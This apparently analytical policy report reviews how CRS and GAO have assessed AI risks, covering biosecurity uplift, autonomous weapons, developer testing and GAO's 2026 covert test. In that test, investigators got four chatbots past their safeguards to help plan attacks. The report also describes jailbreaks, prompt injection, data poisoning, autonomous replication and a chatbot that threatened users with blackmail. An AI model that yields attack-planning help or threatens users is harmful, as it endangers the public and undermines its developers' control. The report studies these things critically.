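Kuiken uses the term "de-skilling" to mean that AI takes over procedures that used to require hands-on experience, so more people, including non-experts, can carry them out. The main evidence was an exercise in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course in which students asked chatbots for information that someone could use to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested pathogens, explained how to produce them, named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders, and recommended that anyone without the skills hire a laboratory.

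Kuiken also gave the main objection, that people who have the information may still be unable to use it to cause harm. The report called the severity of the problem an "open debate". That was fair in 2023, since the exercise tested what chatbots would tell people, and nobody tested whether the students could do the work. Kuiken doesn't mention a comparison group of students who used only a search engine, so readers can't tell how much the chatbots added.

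Kuiken returned to the subject in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, an In Focus published on 16 July 2026. It is mostly about design, and leaves out the MIT exercise and the word "de-skilling". Its main worry is that AI could produce dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss, a possibility Kuiken attributes to NIST. It also offers some reassurance, mainly that a design on a computer may not work, and someone would have to make and test it to find out. Kuiken also quotes Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, who said in June that she was not seeing chatbots come up with "a brand-new idea".

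By 16 November, the Congressional Research Service had dropped Doudna's remark. The revision also says AI "is being used" with biological tools to design drugs, where the earlier version said it "could be". It introduced the term "uplift" for an AI model's ability to increase a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but Kuiken doesn't say how large that increase is or cite any study that measured it.

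The revision does add a real case. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had found ways around its models' biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain parts of the world. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and didn't claim they meant harm. The case is good evidence that people can get past the safeguards, but it doesn't show what a novice could achieve after doing so.

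The reassurances in the 2026 paper don't address novices either. A novice trying to copy a known virus has to successfully repeat laboratory steps that trained people have carried out before, which doesn't require a new idea or an untested design. The question is whether a chatbot can replace the training.

### The laboratory trial

A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested this more directly than anything Kuiken cites. Among its 153 participants, all laboratory novices, those who had help from AI did not do significantly better on the main outcome than those without it. The trial measured what people could do at a laboratory bench, which the MIT exercise was not designed to measure. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was more capable than the other from the start.

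Both versions of Kuiken's In Focus came out after the trial, and neither mentions it. The omission is significant, especially in the November version, where Kuiken told Congress that AI might increase people's skills. The trial would have shown legislators that someone had tried to measure the increase and found no clear one. It also supports the objection Kuiken reported in 2023 about the difference between information and ability.

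The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, which are weaker than those available when CRS revised its paper. A trial with 153 people can miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that AI gave no help. The trial also can't show how much AI would help someone who already has some training, such as the scientists in Anthropic's report.

Still, the trial is a reason to doubt more confident claims. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* states that the barriers to bioterrorism are falling and that AI and biotechnology will make them fall faster. CRS's wording, "may", is easier to defend, but it would be more useful with the trial's result alongside it. Kuiken relied on other people's tests throughout, while GAO ran its own covert test of chatbots in 2026.

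### Human judgment and autonomous weapons

A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires all weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Sayler explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, this does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander who studies an area, decides that the conditions are right and launches a drone has exercised judgment, even if the drone then picks its own targets.

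Sayler makes the point even more directly in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which notes that the requirement does not mean a human is "in the loop", the usual term for a person who selects the targets. A member of Congress who supports the directive because they believe a person approves every strike would learn from these papers that this is a mistake. Governments are still arguing over the same distinction. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at talks in Geneva in March, several states wanted a binding requirement for human "judgment and control".

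Sayler mostly addresses unintended behavior by describing the Pentagon's rules. The military must test whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended must stop the attack or request instructions from its operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the military must test it again. These requirements are sensible, but the primer gives no evidence of how well any weapon meets them.

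The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, on how autonomous weapons could fail. He lists hacking, manipulation by an enemy, unexpected interactions with the environment, and ordinary malfunctions. Automated weapons can also fail in these ways, but the paper adds that an autonomous weapon could kill more soldiers or civilians because its operator could not step in to stop the attack.

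This is a form of loss of control, although Sayler doesn't use the term. Sayler's description is also these papers' clearest explanation of the problem, since it shows how a small error can become a large one when nobody can intervene. The same reasoning applies to an agent on a computer network, but a staffer interested in chatbots or cybersecurity has little reason to open a paper about arms control talks.

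### Whether the risks share a cause or add up

CRS has good reasons to divide the subject this way. Congress divides its work among committees, and the people who oversee the Pentagon need different details from those who oversee biological research. The remedies also differ, since screening DNA orders does not stop a cyberattack. Specialists can also make claims that are precise enough to test. It is much easier to check that the attackers targeted about 30 organizations, or that the Pentagon's directive does not require manual control, than to check that AI may be dangerous.

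Because CRS covers these subjects in separate papers, a staffer would have to read two of them to learn that the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy leaves out the kind of hacking agent the Pentagon is interested in. According to Sayler's primer, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so a military hacking agent is exempt from its rules on human judgment and testing. The paper on agentic AI and cyberattacks describes the Pentagon's interest in agents that could conduct digital operations faster than people can, but doesn't mention the exemption. Sayler worked on both papers, so CRS clearly knew about it.

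None of these papers discusses whether the risks have a common cause, although they contain evidence that some do. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards with a false story, and the scientists in Anthropic's 2026 report got past its biological safeguards. Kuiken's 2023 report cites a study in which an AI system refused requests about certain illicit compounds, though the researchers thought different wording might get around the refusals. In each case the weakness is in the model's safeguards. If the same weakness allows misuse for both hacking and biology, fixing it would reduce both risks, and Congress might reasonably spend more on it than either risk alone would justify.

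CRS also doesn't assess these risks together in these papers. A general-purpose model could help one person break into a hospital's network and another grow a pathogen, and it could also do damage without anyone asking it to. Someone deciding whether the developer should test the model before release needs to consider all three possibilities. A legislator who reads about one danger at a time could judge each too small to justify a testing requirement, even if the combined risk is large enough.

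CRS came closest to considering AI risks together in 2023, when Kuiken warned that the risks of AI and biology may "compound" as the two fields converge, but that warning was about risks within biology. The 2026 In Focus describes safety frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic that both list cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Kuiken doesn't explain what loss of control means or why the companies list it with the other two. CRS therefore told Congress that two leading developers consider these risks together, but did not do so itself.

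A combined analysis would be more speculative than a paper on one subject, and CRS has reason to be careful about speculation. But its analysts could start with the evidence they have already published about safeguards that people get around and systems that operators cannot stop. Sayler's longer report on emerging military technologies covers several technologies and would be a natural place for such an analysis, as would a confidential memorandum. No title on CRS's November 2026 list indicates that a paper contains one.

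## What have GAO's technology assessments said about the dangers of generative AI?

GAO has studied the dangers of generative AI mainly by reading what developers publish and asking them questions. It has therefore told Congress more about how companies test their models than CRS's general papers have, but has given little evidence of how well those tests work. GAO has also explicitly warned of loss of control, although its example is misleading.

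### From the 2018 forum to the 2021 framework

In July 2017 the Comptroller General brought 21 experts from industry, government, universities and nonprofits to Washington for a two-day forum on AI. GAO summarized their discussion, along with interviews and published research, in *Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications* (2018). GAO chose to look closely at cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, but not at generative AI. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, a month before the forum.

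The experts' worries included biased data, lost jobs and laws that did not fit the new technology. One warned that someone could alter an image of a yield sign so that a computer would identify it with certainty as a stop sign. A participant also said that an attacker could easily sabotage vehicles, security systems or weapons that relied on AI. In both examples, the AI does harm because someone has tampered with it or its input, not because it is very capable.

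The introduction covered artificial general intelligence, which GAO called general AI, in a few sentences. GAO gave HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Lieutenant Commander Data from *Star Trek* as fictional examples, and reported that "some observers" thought general AI was unlikely for decades. It did not name these observers there or mention anyone who expected general AI sooner.

Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist at the time, was blunter in GAO's podcast about the forum. After the host brought up Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, Persons said the forum's main lesson was "be not afraid". He advised listeners to be concerned but not overly concerned, since the films were not reality. That was sensible advice about the systems of 2018, which scored borrowers and matched faces, but the films being fiction is not evidence either way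 about what later systems might do.

The forum report is a fairly reliable record of what the experts thought. The experts could comment on an outline and a draft, and two others who had not attended also reviewed the draft. GAO wrote "forum participants" only when more than one person had contributed to a point, but readers can't tell from the phrase how many agreed.

After the forum report, GAO published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Accountability Framework* (2021), a guide with questions for managers and auditors about an AI system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor could use it to ask who is responsible for an agency's fraud detector, where its data came from and whether anyone checks it for mistakes. The framework does not assess how dangerous AI is. GAO based it on a literature review, and program officials and outside experts validated its main practices.

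### What eight developers told GAO

In 2023 Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, both Democrats, asked GAO to assess the harms of generative AI, and GAO responded with a series of studies. For the first, *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (2024), it searched the literature published since 2022 and interviewed eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage AI risks.

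This study mostly explains how the technology works, but GAO also described what sets frontier models apart, writing that they may pose greater risks "related to fact checking or contextual awareness". That is an odd choice, because the White House commitments, which GAO used to select the companies, covered much graver dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A legislator relying on GAO's description would think the problem with the most powerful models is that they get facts wrong.

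GAO explained emergent abilities better. It noted that they may not become apparent until a model is finished or in use, which gives readers a reason to doubt a test that finds no problems. CRS's In Focus no longer included that reason in 2025. GAO also pointed out that the methods developers use to make a model behave well can instead steer it toward malicious behavior.

*Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (October 2024) deals more directly with safety. GAO drew on interviews with the same eight companies, their white papers and model cards (documents in which developers describe what a model can and cannot do), and a NIST publication on attacks against AI systems. It also asked selected experts to comment on a draft.

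GAO found that developers commonly run benchmark tests, have teams with varied expertise evaluate a model before release, write privacy and safety policies, and monitor use after release. They also do red teaming, in which people look for a model's flaws by trying to make it misbehave. Several developers said their red teams look at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and "autonomous replication". GAO did not explain the last term, which usually means a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help.

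That list covers some of the gravest risks people associate with AI, but GAO reported none of the companies' results. A senator who read it would learn that several companies check whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, but not what they found.

A legislator can learn even less about danger from the benchmarks. GAO quoted an expert who said that such tests can help measure how harmful a model may be, but the five it listed as examples test general reasoning, mathematical problem solving, grade school math, graduate-level science and Python programming. A high score means that a model is capable, and it might also mean that the model is more dangerous, since programming skill is useful for writing attack software. But none of the five measures how a model would respond to a request for help with an attack.

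GAO gave more space to how people attack models. It covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, as CRS did six months later, and added data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's behavior by tampering with its training data. Unlike a jailbreak, poisoning can corrupt a model before anyone has used it. GAO's example was a chatbot that learned from conversations on a social media platform and soon became known for offensive replies. Poisoning is hard to detect because the changes can be subtle and a developer would have to inspect an enormous amount of data to find them.

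### What interviews with developers can show

GAO acknowledged the main weakness of its evidence in October 2024, writing that it "did not evaluate the efficacy" of the developers' practices and that nobody may fully know how effective they are. It had little choice but to rely on the companies, because it cannot inspect them as it inspects federal departments.

Interviews are still useful for some purposes. A company that tells Congress's auditors it tests for biological risks has probably organized at least some tests, because a false claim could embarrass it later. Admissions of weakness are more credible because companies rarely invent faults in their own products. The developers acknowledged in their documents that their models may produce false output, show bias or succumb to attacks despite their safeguards, although a general disclaimer also protects a company if something goes wrong.

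Interviews are weak evidence of how thoroughly a company tests its models, whether it tests every model, and what it does when a model fails. An expert told GAO that developers may not use their multi-disciplinary teams for all their models. GAO also wrote that an evaluation may lead a developer to delay a release, but gave no example. If a company has never held back a model after a bad result, its tests may have little effect on its decisions.

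GAO also made the claims hard to check by leaving out company names. It usually attributed a practice to "one developer" or "several", so readers cannot compare the claim with a company's record. "Several" of eight companies could mean three or seven. A legislator would especially want to know which companies did not mention testing for biological or nuclear risks, and whether they ran no such tests or ran them without mentioning it.

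The choice of companies probably made the industry look more careful than it was. All eight had publicly promised to manage AI risks, so the interviews give Congress no information about developers that had made no such promise. GAO used President Biden's 2023 executive order and documents from the developers to identify common industry practices. Those sources show what companies want to be known for doing, but companies are unlikely to publish which tests they skipped.

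Much of the skepticism in the October 2024 study comes from outside experts and researchers, who told GAO or had written that red teaming can miss flaws, that benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and that developers had become less open about that data. These points are reasons not to treat a list of the companies' practices as a record of how safe their models are, though they do not prove that the companies' tests fail.

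### Five risks to people

GAO widened the subject in April 2025 with *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, lists the report's five human risks as unsafe systems, a lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and a lack of accountability.

GAO describes an unsafe system as one whose output compromises safety, for example by giving inaccurate information or enabling malicious behavior. Making models more accurate would reduce the first danger, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine. But it could increase the second, because a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous only if they are correct. Congress therefore needs to consider the two dangers separately.

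GAO warned that a poorly secured system could reveal personal information from the vast data behind it, according to FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks*. In October 2024, GAO had reported that developers filter out such information before training, but that some kinds are easier to find than others. For example, an email address has an obvious form, while an identification number can look like any other number.

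According to FedScoop, the cybersecurity risk GAO describes is that attacks can get past a model's security and allow unsafe or intrusive uses. This risk involves attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI.

GAO warned about bias before it wrote about chatbots. A participant in the 2017 forum stressed that biased data produce biased results and cited reporting on racial bias in an algorithm that courts and parole boards used. GAO made the same point about generative models in June 2024, writing that they inherit the characteristics of their training data.

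A lack of accountability makes each of the other four risks harder to deal with. According to MeriTalk, GAO wrote that generative AI systems remain largely "black boxes" because even their designers do not fully understand how the systems produce their output. Developers also publish little about where their training data came from. So if a model rejects qualified job applicants, an outside researcher may be unable to tell whether the cause is its data, its later training or the employer's instructions.

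In its forum report, GAO described a coming "third wave" of AI that would be able to explain its decisions. Eight years after the forum, GAO was still telling Congress that developers cannot fully explain their generative AI systems.

The five risks also overlap. If an attacker tricks a hospital's chatbot into revealing patients' records, the system is unsafe, insecure and bad for privacy, and nobody may be able to say exactly why it failed. GAO groups the risks by type, not severity, so a chatbot that invents a court case and one that helps someone make a weapon can both count as unsafe systems, although the second could kill many people. GAO's summary includes figures for electricity, such as an estimate that data centers used about 4 percent of American power in 2022, but none for the five human risks, which are harder to measure. Without even a rough ranking, the summary doesn't help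 a legislator who has time for only one of the five risks decide which to choose.

### GAO's example of loss of control

GAO's April 2025 assessment mentioned loss of control in its discussion of unsafe systems. According to FedScoop, the assessment called this a potential emergent safety risk, in which a system may start threatening users with blackmail, claiming to spy on people and behaving in other harmful ways.

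AI safety researchers define loss of control by whether a system's operators still have power over it, not by how unpleasant the system is. GAO's example fits a chatbot that threatens a user, which may be frightening, but its developer can usually retrain it or switch it off. The researchers' definition would much better fit an agent that copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach, even if the agent were perfectly polite.

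FedScoop does not name the system GAO had in mind, but the description closely matches press reports about Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot threatened some users and claimed to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, so it clearly still had control over the chatbot, even though the chatbot had behaved in ways Microsoft did not want.

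GAO's example has some merit. No developer wants its chatbot to blackmail customers, so if a chatbot tries to, its training did not reliably direct it. The same failure in a much more capable agent with access to a company's email and bank accounts could do real damage before anyone stopped it. Threats in a chat window are therefore a mild case of one part of the problem, and they become serious only when the system can carry them out or keep people from intervening.

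The example matters because a legislator who thinks loss of control means threatening messages might ask companies for better content filters, which would do nothing about an agent that its operators cannot shut down. Operators need limits on what an agent can reach, a way to notice when it exceeds them, and a working shutdown procedure. GAO had a better example in its own October 2024 study, which reported that several companies test for autonomous replication.

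Still, GAO raised the subject fifteen months before Kuiken's CRS paper on biosecurity did, and a staffer who reads even a poor example will at least know to ask about it.

### Why GAO avoids definitive statements

GAO said in April 2025 that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the five risks because generative AI was changing rapidly and private developers were not disclosing some key technical information. GAO described both the benefits and the risks as "unknown or unclear".

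The eight companies did not give GAO detailed information about their training data, and their documents treated the data as proprietary. GAO wrote in October 2024 that it could not evaluate how well the companies follow their own policies on what goes into the data without that information. For example, if a developer says it removed papers on making viruses more contagious before training a model, nobody outside the company can check this without seeing the data or how the company filtered it.

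Secrecy explains only part of the uncertainty, however. Researchers can test many dangers without confidential information from the developer. The result of the February 2026 laboratory trial with novices, for example, did not depend on knowing what was in the training data. And if a model's designers do not fully understand how it produces its output, publishing every technical detail would let more people study the problem but would not solve it.

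Experts also disagree about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially those they expect in the future, as the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* acknowledges in its foreword. More disclosure about current models would reduce this disagreement but not end it, because some of it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

GAO's wording about national security became more cautious between 2023 and 2025. In June 2023, GAO told Congress in a two-page Spotlight, *Generative AI* (2023), that the technology "presents substantial risks to national security". A year later GAO wrote only that it may present such risks, and in 2025 that it may "create or elevate" them. Models became much more capable in those two years, so the change is unlikely to mean that the danger had shrunk. GAO may have dropped the word "substantial" because a full assessment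 has to meet a stricter standard of evidence than a Spotlight.

GAO's cautious wording is accurate but easy to misread. "Unclear" means that GAO could not tell how large a risk is, but a busy reader could take it to mean that the risk is small. GAO could have helped readers by distinguishing the risks that nobody has measured from those for which the measurements conflict.

### Malicious use and AI agents

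GAO was much more definite in its December 2025 Spotlight, *Malicious Use of Generative AI*. It wrote that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and that NIST and others had found that nobody can fully secure any AI system. It also wrote, without attributing the claim, that developers mainly have incentives to improve performance, not to address security problems such as malicious use.

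The evidence in the Spotlight is thin. GAO does not describe its methods, cites only one reference, and says the paper is not an audit product. GAO's chief scientist reviewed the paper. GAO reports that researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards a day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. It also mentions an academic study that reported that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing (tricking people with fake messages) by more than 95 percent. GAO names neither the system nor the study in the text.

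GAO made its firmest statements about danger in a two-page paper with no stated method, eight months after saying in a full assessment that definitive statements were difficult. The two positions are compatible. A few successful attacks are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and researchers have repeatedly broken safeguards. Showing how often criminals do this, or how much harm results, would take much more evidence. An incendiary device is dangerous but far less destructive than a weapon of mass destruction, and getting instructions for one does not show how hard it would be to get instructions for something worse.

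The remark about incentives is also relevant to the 2023 and 2024 interviews. If companies have more reason to improve performance than security, GAO should give less weight to how they describe their own safety work. GAO had not made that argument in October 2024, when it reported the companies' descriptions at length.

In its malicious-use paper, GAO describes AI agents as tools for people with bad intentions and warns that generative AI combined with agents could carry out complex, open-ended malicious instructions, such as writing and sending phishing emails without further help. Harm from an agent following an innocent instruction is outside the paper's subject because nobody has used the agent maliciously. GAO has a separate Spotlight on AI agents, which the paper lists as related work.

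GAO's next study in this area, on AI and cybersecurity, began in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. GAO planned to ask how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use and benefit from it, what difficulties they face in using it, and what policy options might help. The entry gives the end date only as 2026.

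Answers to those questions could show whether attackers or defenders stand to gain more, which CRS's paper on AI agents and cyberattacks did not say. But GAO's question about attacks concerns "threat actors" who use AI, so it would cover the July attack on Hugging Face only if GAO counts OpenAI's agents themselves as threat actors.

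## What did GAO's 2026 covert test of chatbots establish?

In spring 2026 GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge. It had previously relied on what developers told it about their safeguards. Each chatbot gave GAO's investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 16 October and released it on 18 November. A senator promised hearings the day it was released.

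The test is good evidence that skilled investigators could get past the safeguards on four leading products, but much weaker evidence of how much a real attacker would gain from doing so. GAO acknowledged most of the test's limits in the report, but people who read only a summary or a headline saw few of them.

### Testing products as a customer

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the work. She asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would worsen threats to national security and the economy (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). She was then the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, also asked GAO to review AI and terrorism, in a March 2026 letter published by the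 House Homeland Security Committee (2026). He warned that AI lets extremists produce propaganda and recruitment material cheaply.

GAO had gone undercover before, but usually to check on the government. In another audit released in November, its staff posed as members of the public and reported website accessibility problems to federal agencies. Nine agencies had still not fixed the problems by May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026), and GAO recommended changes at two departments. The chatbot report has no recommendations. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, said this was because GAO had reviewed third-party products. He called the question of what to do next "almost a society or a civilization question".

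GAO has no general power to audit private AI companies, but it can open accounts and test their chatbots without that power. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said the investigators used paid accounts based in the United States. Unlike GAO's earlier interviews with developers, the test gave Congress evidence that did not depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

However, a customer cannot see everything a company does to prevent misuse. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors, or whether a company's staff would have reported a real suspect to the police.

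### What four tests can show

GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. It tested each platform once, randomly assigning two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an economic-harm scenario. The safeguards on all four reacted, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked this information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable" despite some errors.

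GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. For safety reasons, its staff changed some of the checks and did not test every instruction.

GAO's four successful tests are consistent with its earlier warning that no generative AI system is immune to misuse, but they are weak evidence of how often safeguards fail. Even if such a test worked only half the time, four independent tests would all succeed about one time in sixteen. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

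The test also can't show which chatbot is safest. The platforms faced different scenarios, and GAO did not disclose which platform gave which results. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing the harder scenario for a particular company, but one test per product is not enough for a fair comparison.

The most important gap is that nobody attempted the same tasks without a chatbot. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were already on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The danger would therefore come mainly from what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search. GAO suggested that chatbots may save time, since plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours, and may raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

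GAO did not measure either advantage. When Anthropic pointed out the lack of a comparison, GAO replied that one would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate, although it is central to GAO's argument that chatbots make public information more dangerous.

GAO could have measured the advantage by giving some people a chatbot and others only a search engine, then having experts grade the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The February 2026 laboratory trial had a comparison group, but it tested bench work, and its result may not apply to planning on a computer.

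The investigators, who were not novices, put the plans together from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Someone who knew less might have taken much longer or missed a serious error.

### The companies' objections

The four companies commented on the findings before publication, much as a federal department would, and GAO printed their letters. No company showed that the main finding was wrong. Their objections were mostly about its significance and whether it is still true.

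Anthropic made the strongest criticism of GAO's method. It said that GAO could not measure uplift without a baseline, and could not compare models using different scenarios. GAO agreed that its tests did not support comparisons and that they captured only one point in time. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail.

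Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason not to publish its prompts, since they could help someone who intends harm repeat the test. But without them, outside researchers cannot check how much the chatbots contributed.

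OpenAI raised that problem, saying the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. That reply establishes that ChatGPT contributed something, but not how much. If an investigator supplied the most difficult part of a plan, the plan is better evidence of what the investigator could do than of what the chatbot could do.

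OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers. It reviewed 325 responses and said that three fell short of its policies. The small number is limited reassurance, because one dangerous answer can matter more than hundreds of refusals. Legislators could usefully ask which responses contained the information that worried GAO. If only those three did, OpenAI needs to enforce its policies better, but if some of the other 322 did, the policies themselves may allow too much.

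Walsh addressed a similar argument from a company he did not name. Its representatives told GAO that the model had given harmless answers to about a third of more than 300 prompts, refused a third, and suggested something less harmful in response to the rest. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after, "so in this case, those safeguards didn't work".

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI ran the old requests through GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and reported that it generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT".

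The companies may be right, but the public evidence for these improvements comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's check was also easier to pass than a new covert test would be, because its staff reused requests that GAO had written for an older model, while an investigator testing the new model could respond to its answers. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, so developers will probably be able to say that any similar audit tested an old version. GAO could answer that objection by repeating the test regularly.

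SpaceXAI added that its moderation varies by account type and that it considers paid American accounts less risky than free or foreign ones. The result for Grok may therefore not apply to every user, but an attacker in the United States could also pay for an account.

### From the report to the headlines

GAO concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse "represents a growing risk to national and economic security". The first statement is very cautious, but the second goes beyond what the test can support, because one round of tests cannot show that a risk is growing. GAO would need an earlier round for comparison, or other evidence. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a conventional technology assessment released the same month, includes some such evidence for cyberattacks, drawn from industry reporting.

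GAO was less careful in Fast Facts, the short summary at the top of the report's web page. There it wrote that its prompts had "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", whereas in its longer summary it wrote that they had produced information that "could assist" someone planning an attack. In Fast Facts, GAO also dropped the qualifier from "could have taken weeks or months" and simply contrasted hours with "weeks or months". It also released a 12-minute video with "went undercover" in the title.

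In the video, Walsh said the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The test was about misuse, but a legislator could take that remark as a warning about loss of control. Walsh put it better in a later interview, Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, where he said "this isn't AI coming for us" but AI making it easier for people to harm each other.

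In the video, Walsh also compared the technology to Skynet, saying that current AI seemed to be "a step before that". The comparison was less reassuring than the message in GAO's 2018 podcast.

Hassan said the report made clear that the threat from AI to public safety "is no longer theoretical". That is fair if she meant that popular chatbots will give out information useful for an attack, which GAO showed they had done, but less fair if she meant attacks themselves, since GAO only simulated the planning. She also said that without action by Congress, a major attack planned and carried out with AI was a question of "when — not if", but GAO's report contains no forecast that would support this.

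Hassan's claim that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours also leaves out the investigators' experience and the other sources they used. Her news release did mention that the platforms had refused at first, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026).

That newspaper's headline is the furthest from what GAO wrote. "Fail" suggests an official test with a passing grade, but GAO had not set a passing grade. The CBS News headline said the platforms planned an attack "when asked to", but the story reported that one had initially refused requests for details. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) is closer to GAO's title, but it describes the platforms as generating the plans, while GAO's title describes testers using the platforms to create them. An Associated Press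 story, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026), kept the investigators' role in the headline.

The table shows whether seven of the qualifications in GAO's report also appear in Fast Facts, one full news story, the remarks by Hassan that reporters quoted, and the headlines of the ten news stories about the test that this section names.

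| Qualification in GAO's report | Fast Facts | IBTimes UK story | Hassan's quoted remarks | Ten headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The details were already public | Yes | No | No | None |
| The platforms refused some requests | No | Yes | No | One |
| The time needed could vary | No | No | No | None |
| The results apply to the versions tested | Date only | Yes | No | None |
| There were too few trials for statistics | No | Yes | No | None |
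| The products cannot be compared | No | Yes | No | None |
| GAO did not measure the advantage over a search | No | Yes | No | None |

Headlines are too short for seven qualifications, and a senator arguing for a law has little reason to list them. But GAO wrote the Fast Facts summary itself, and many congressional staff may read nothing else. A reader would have learned more about the test's limits from the IBTimes UK story than from Fast Facts. GAO could have fixed much of this by adding a sentence saying it had tested each platform once and had not compared the results with an ordinary search.

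### The promised hearings

The report came out 33 days after its date, three days longer than the delay a requester may ask for. The congressional elections took place in between. By then, Hassan was preparing to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, so she could promise a hearing rather than just ask for one.

She said that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027, would examine the risks of AI to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She called for legislation and said she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. She also proposed stronger safeguards before release, regular updates to those safeguards, and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity. GAO said it would send copies of the report to several congressional committees.

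As of December 2026, the hearing had not taken place. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had held a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish the research, and decided that keeping quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

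## What oversight options have the two agencies put before Congress?

Senator Hassan called for legislation after GAO's chatbot test, but GAO had not proposed any. Her committee would have to rely mainly on CRS for legislative options, and CRS's fullest list is in Laurie Harris's June 2025 report on regulation. Harris describes many ways to guide or support AI developers but very few ways to stop one from releasing a dangerous model.

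According to the Congressional Research Service report, members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned AI since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency broad power over how companies develop or use AI. Many of the more recent bills called for voluntary guidelines and reports on companies' own tests rather than bans and independent testing.

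### Three approaches to regulation

Harris groups the approaches by what a rule would apply to, such as the technology itself. Examples of rules on the technology are President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required the developers of certain powerful models to report to the government, and a 2023 House bill that would have required a disclaimer on everything generative AI produces. Harris writes that such rules might hold developers to account in a more targeted way, but might also be too rigid to cover the risks of a technology that changes so fast.

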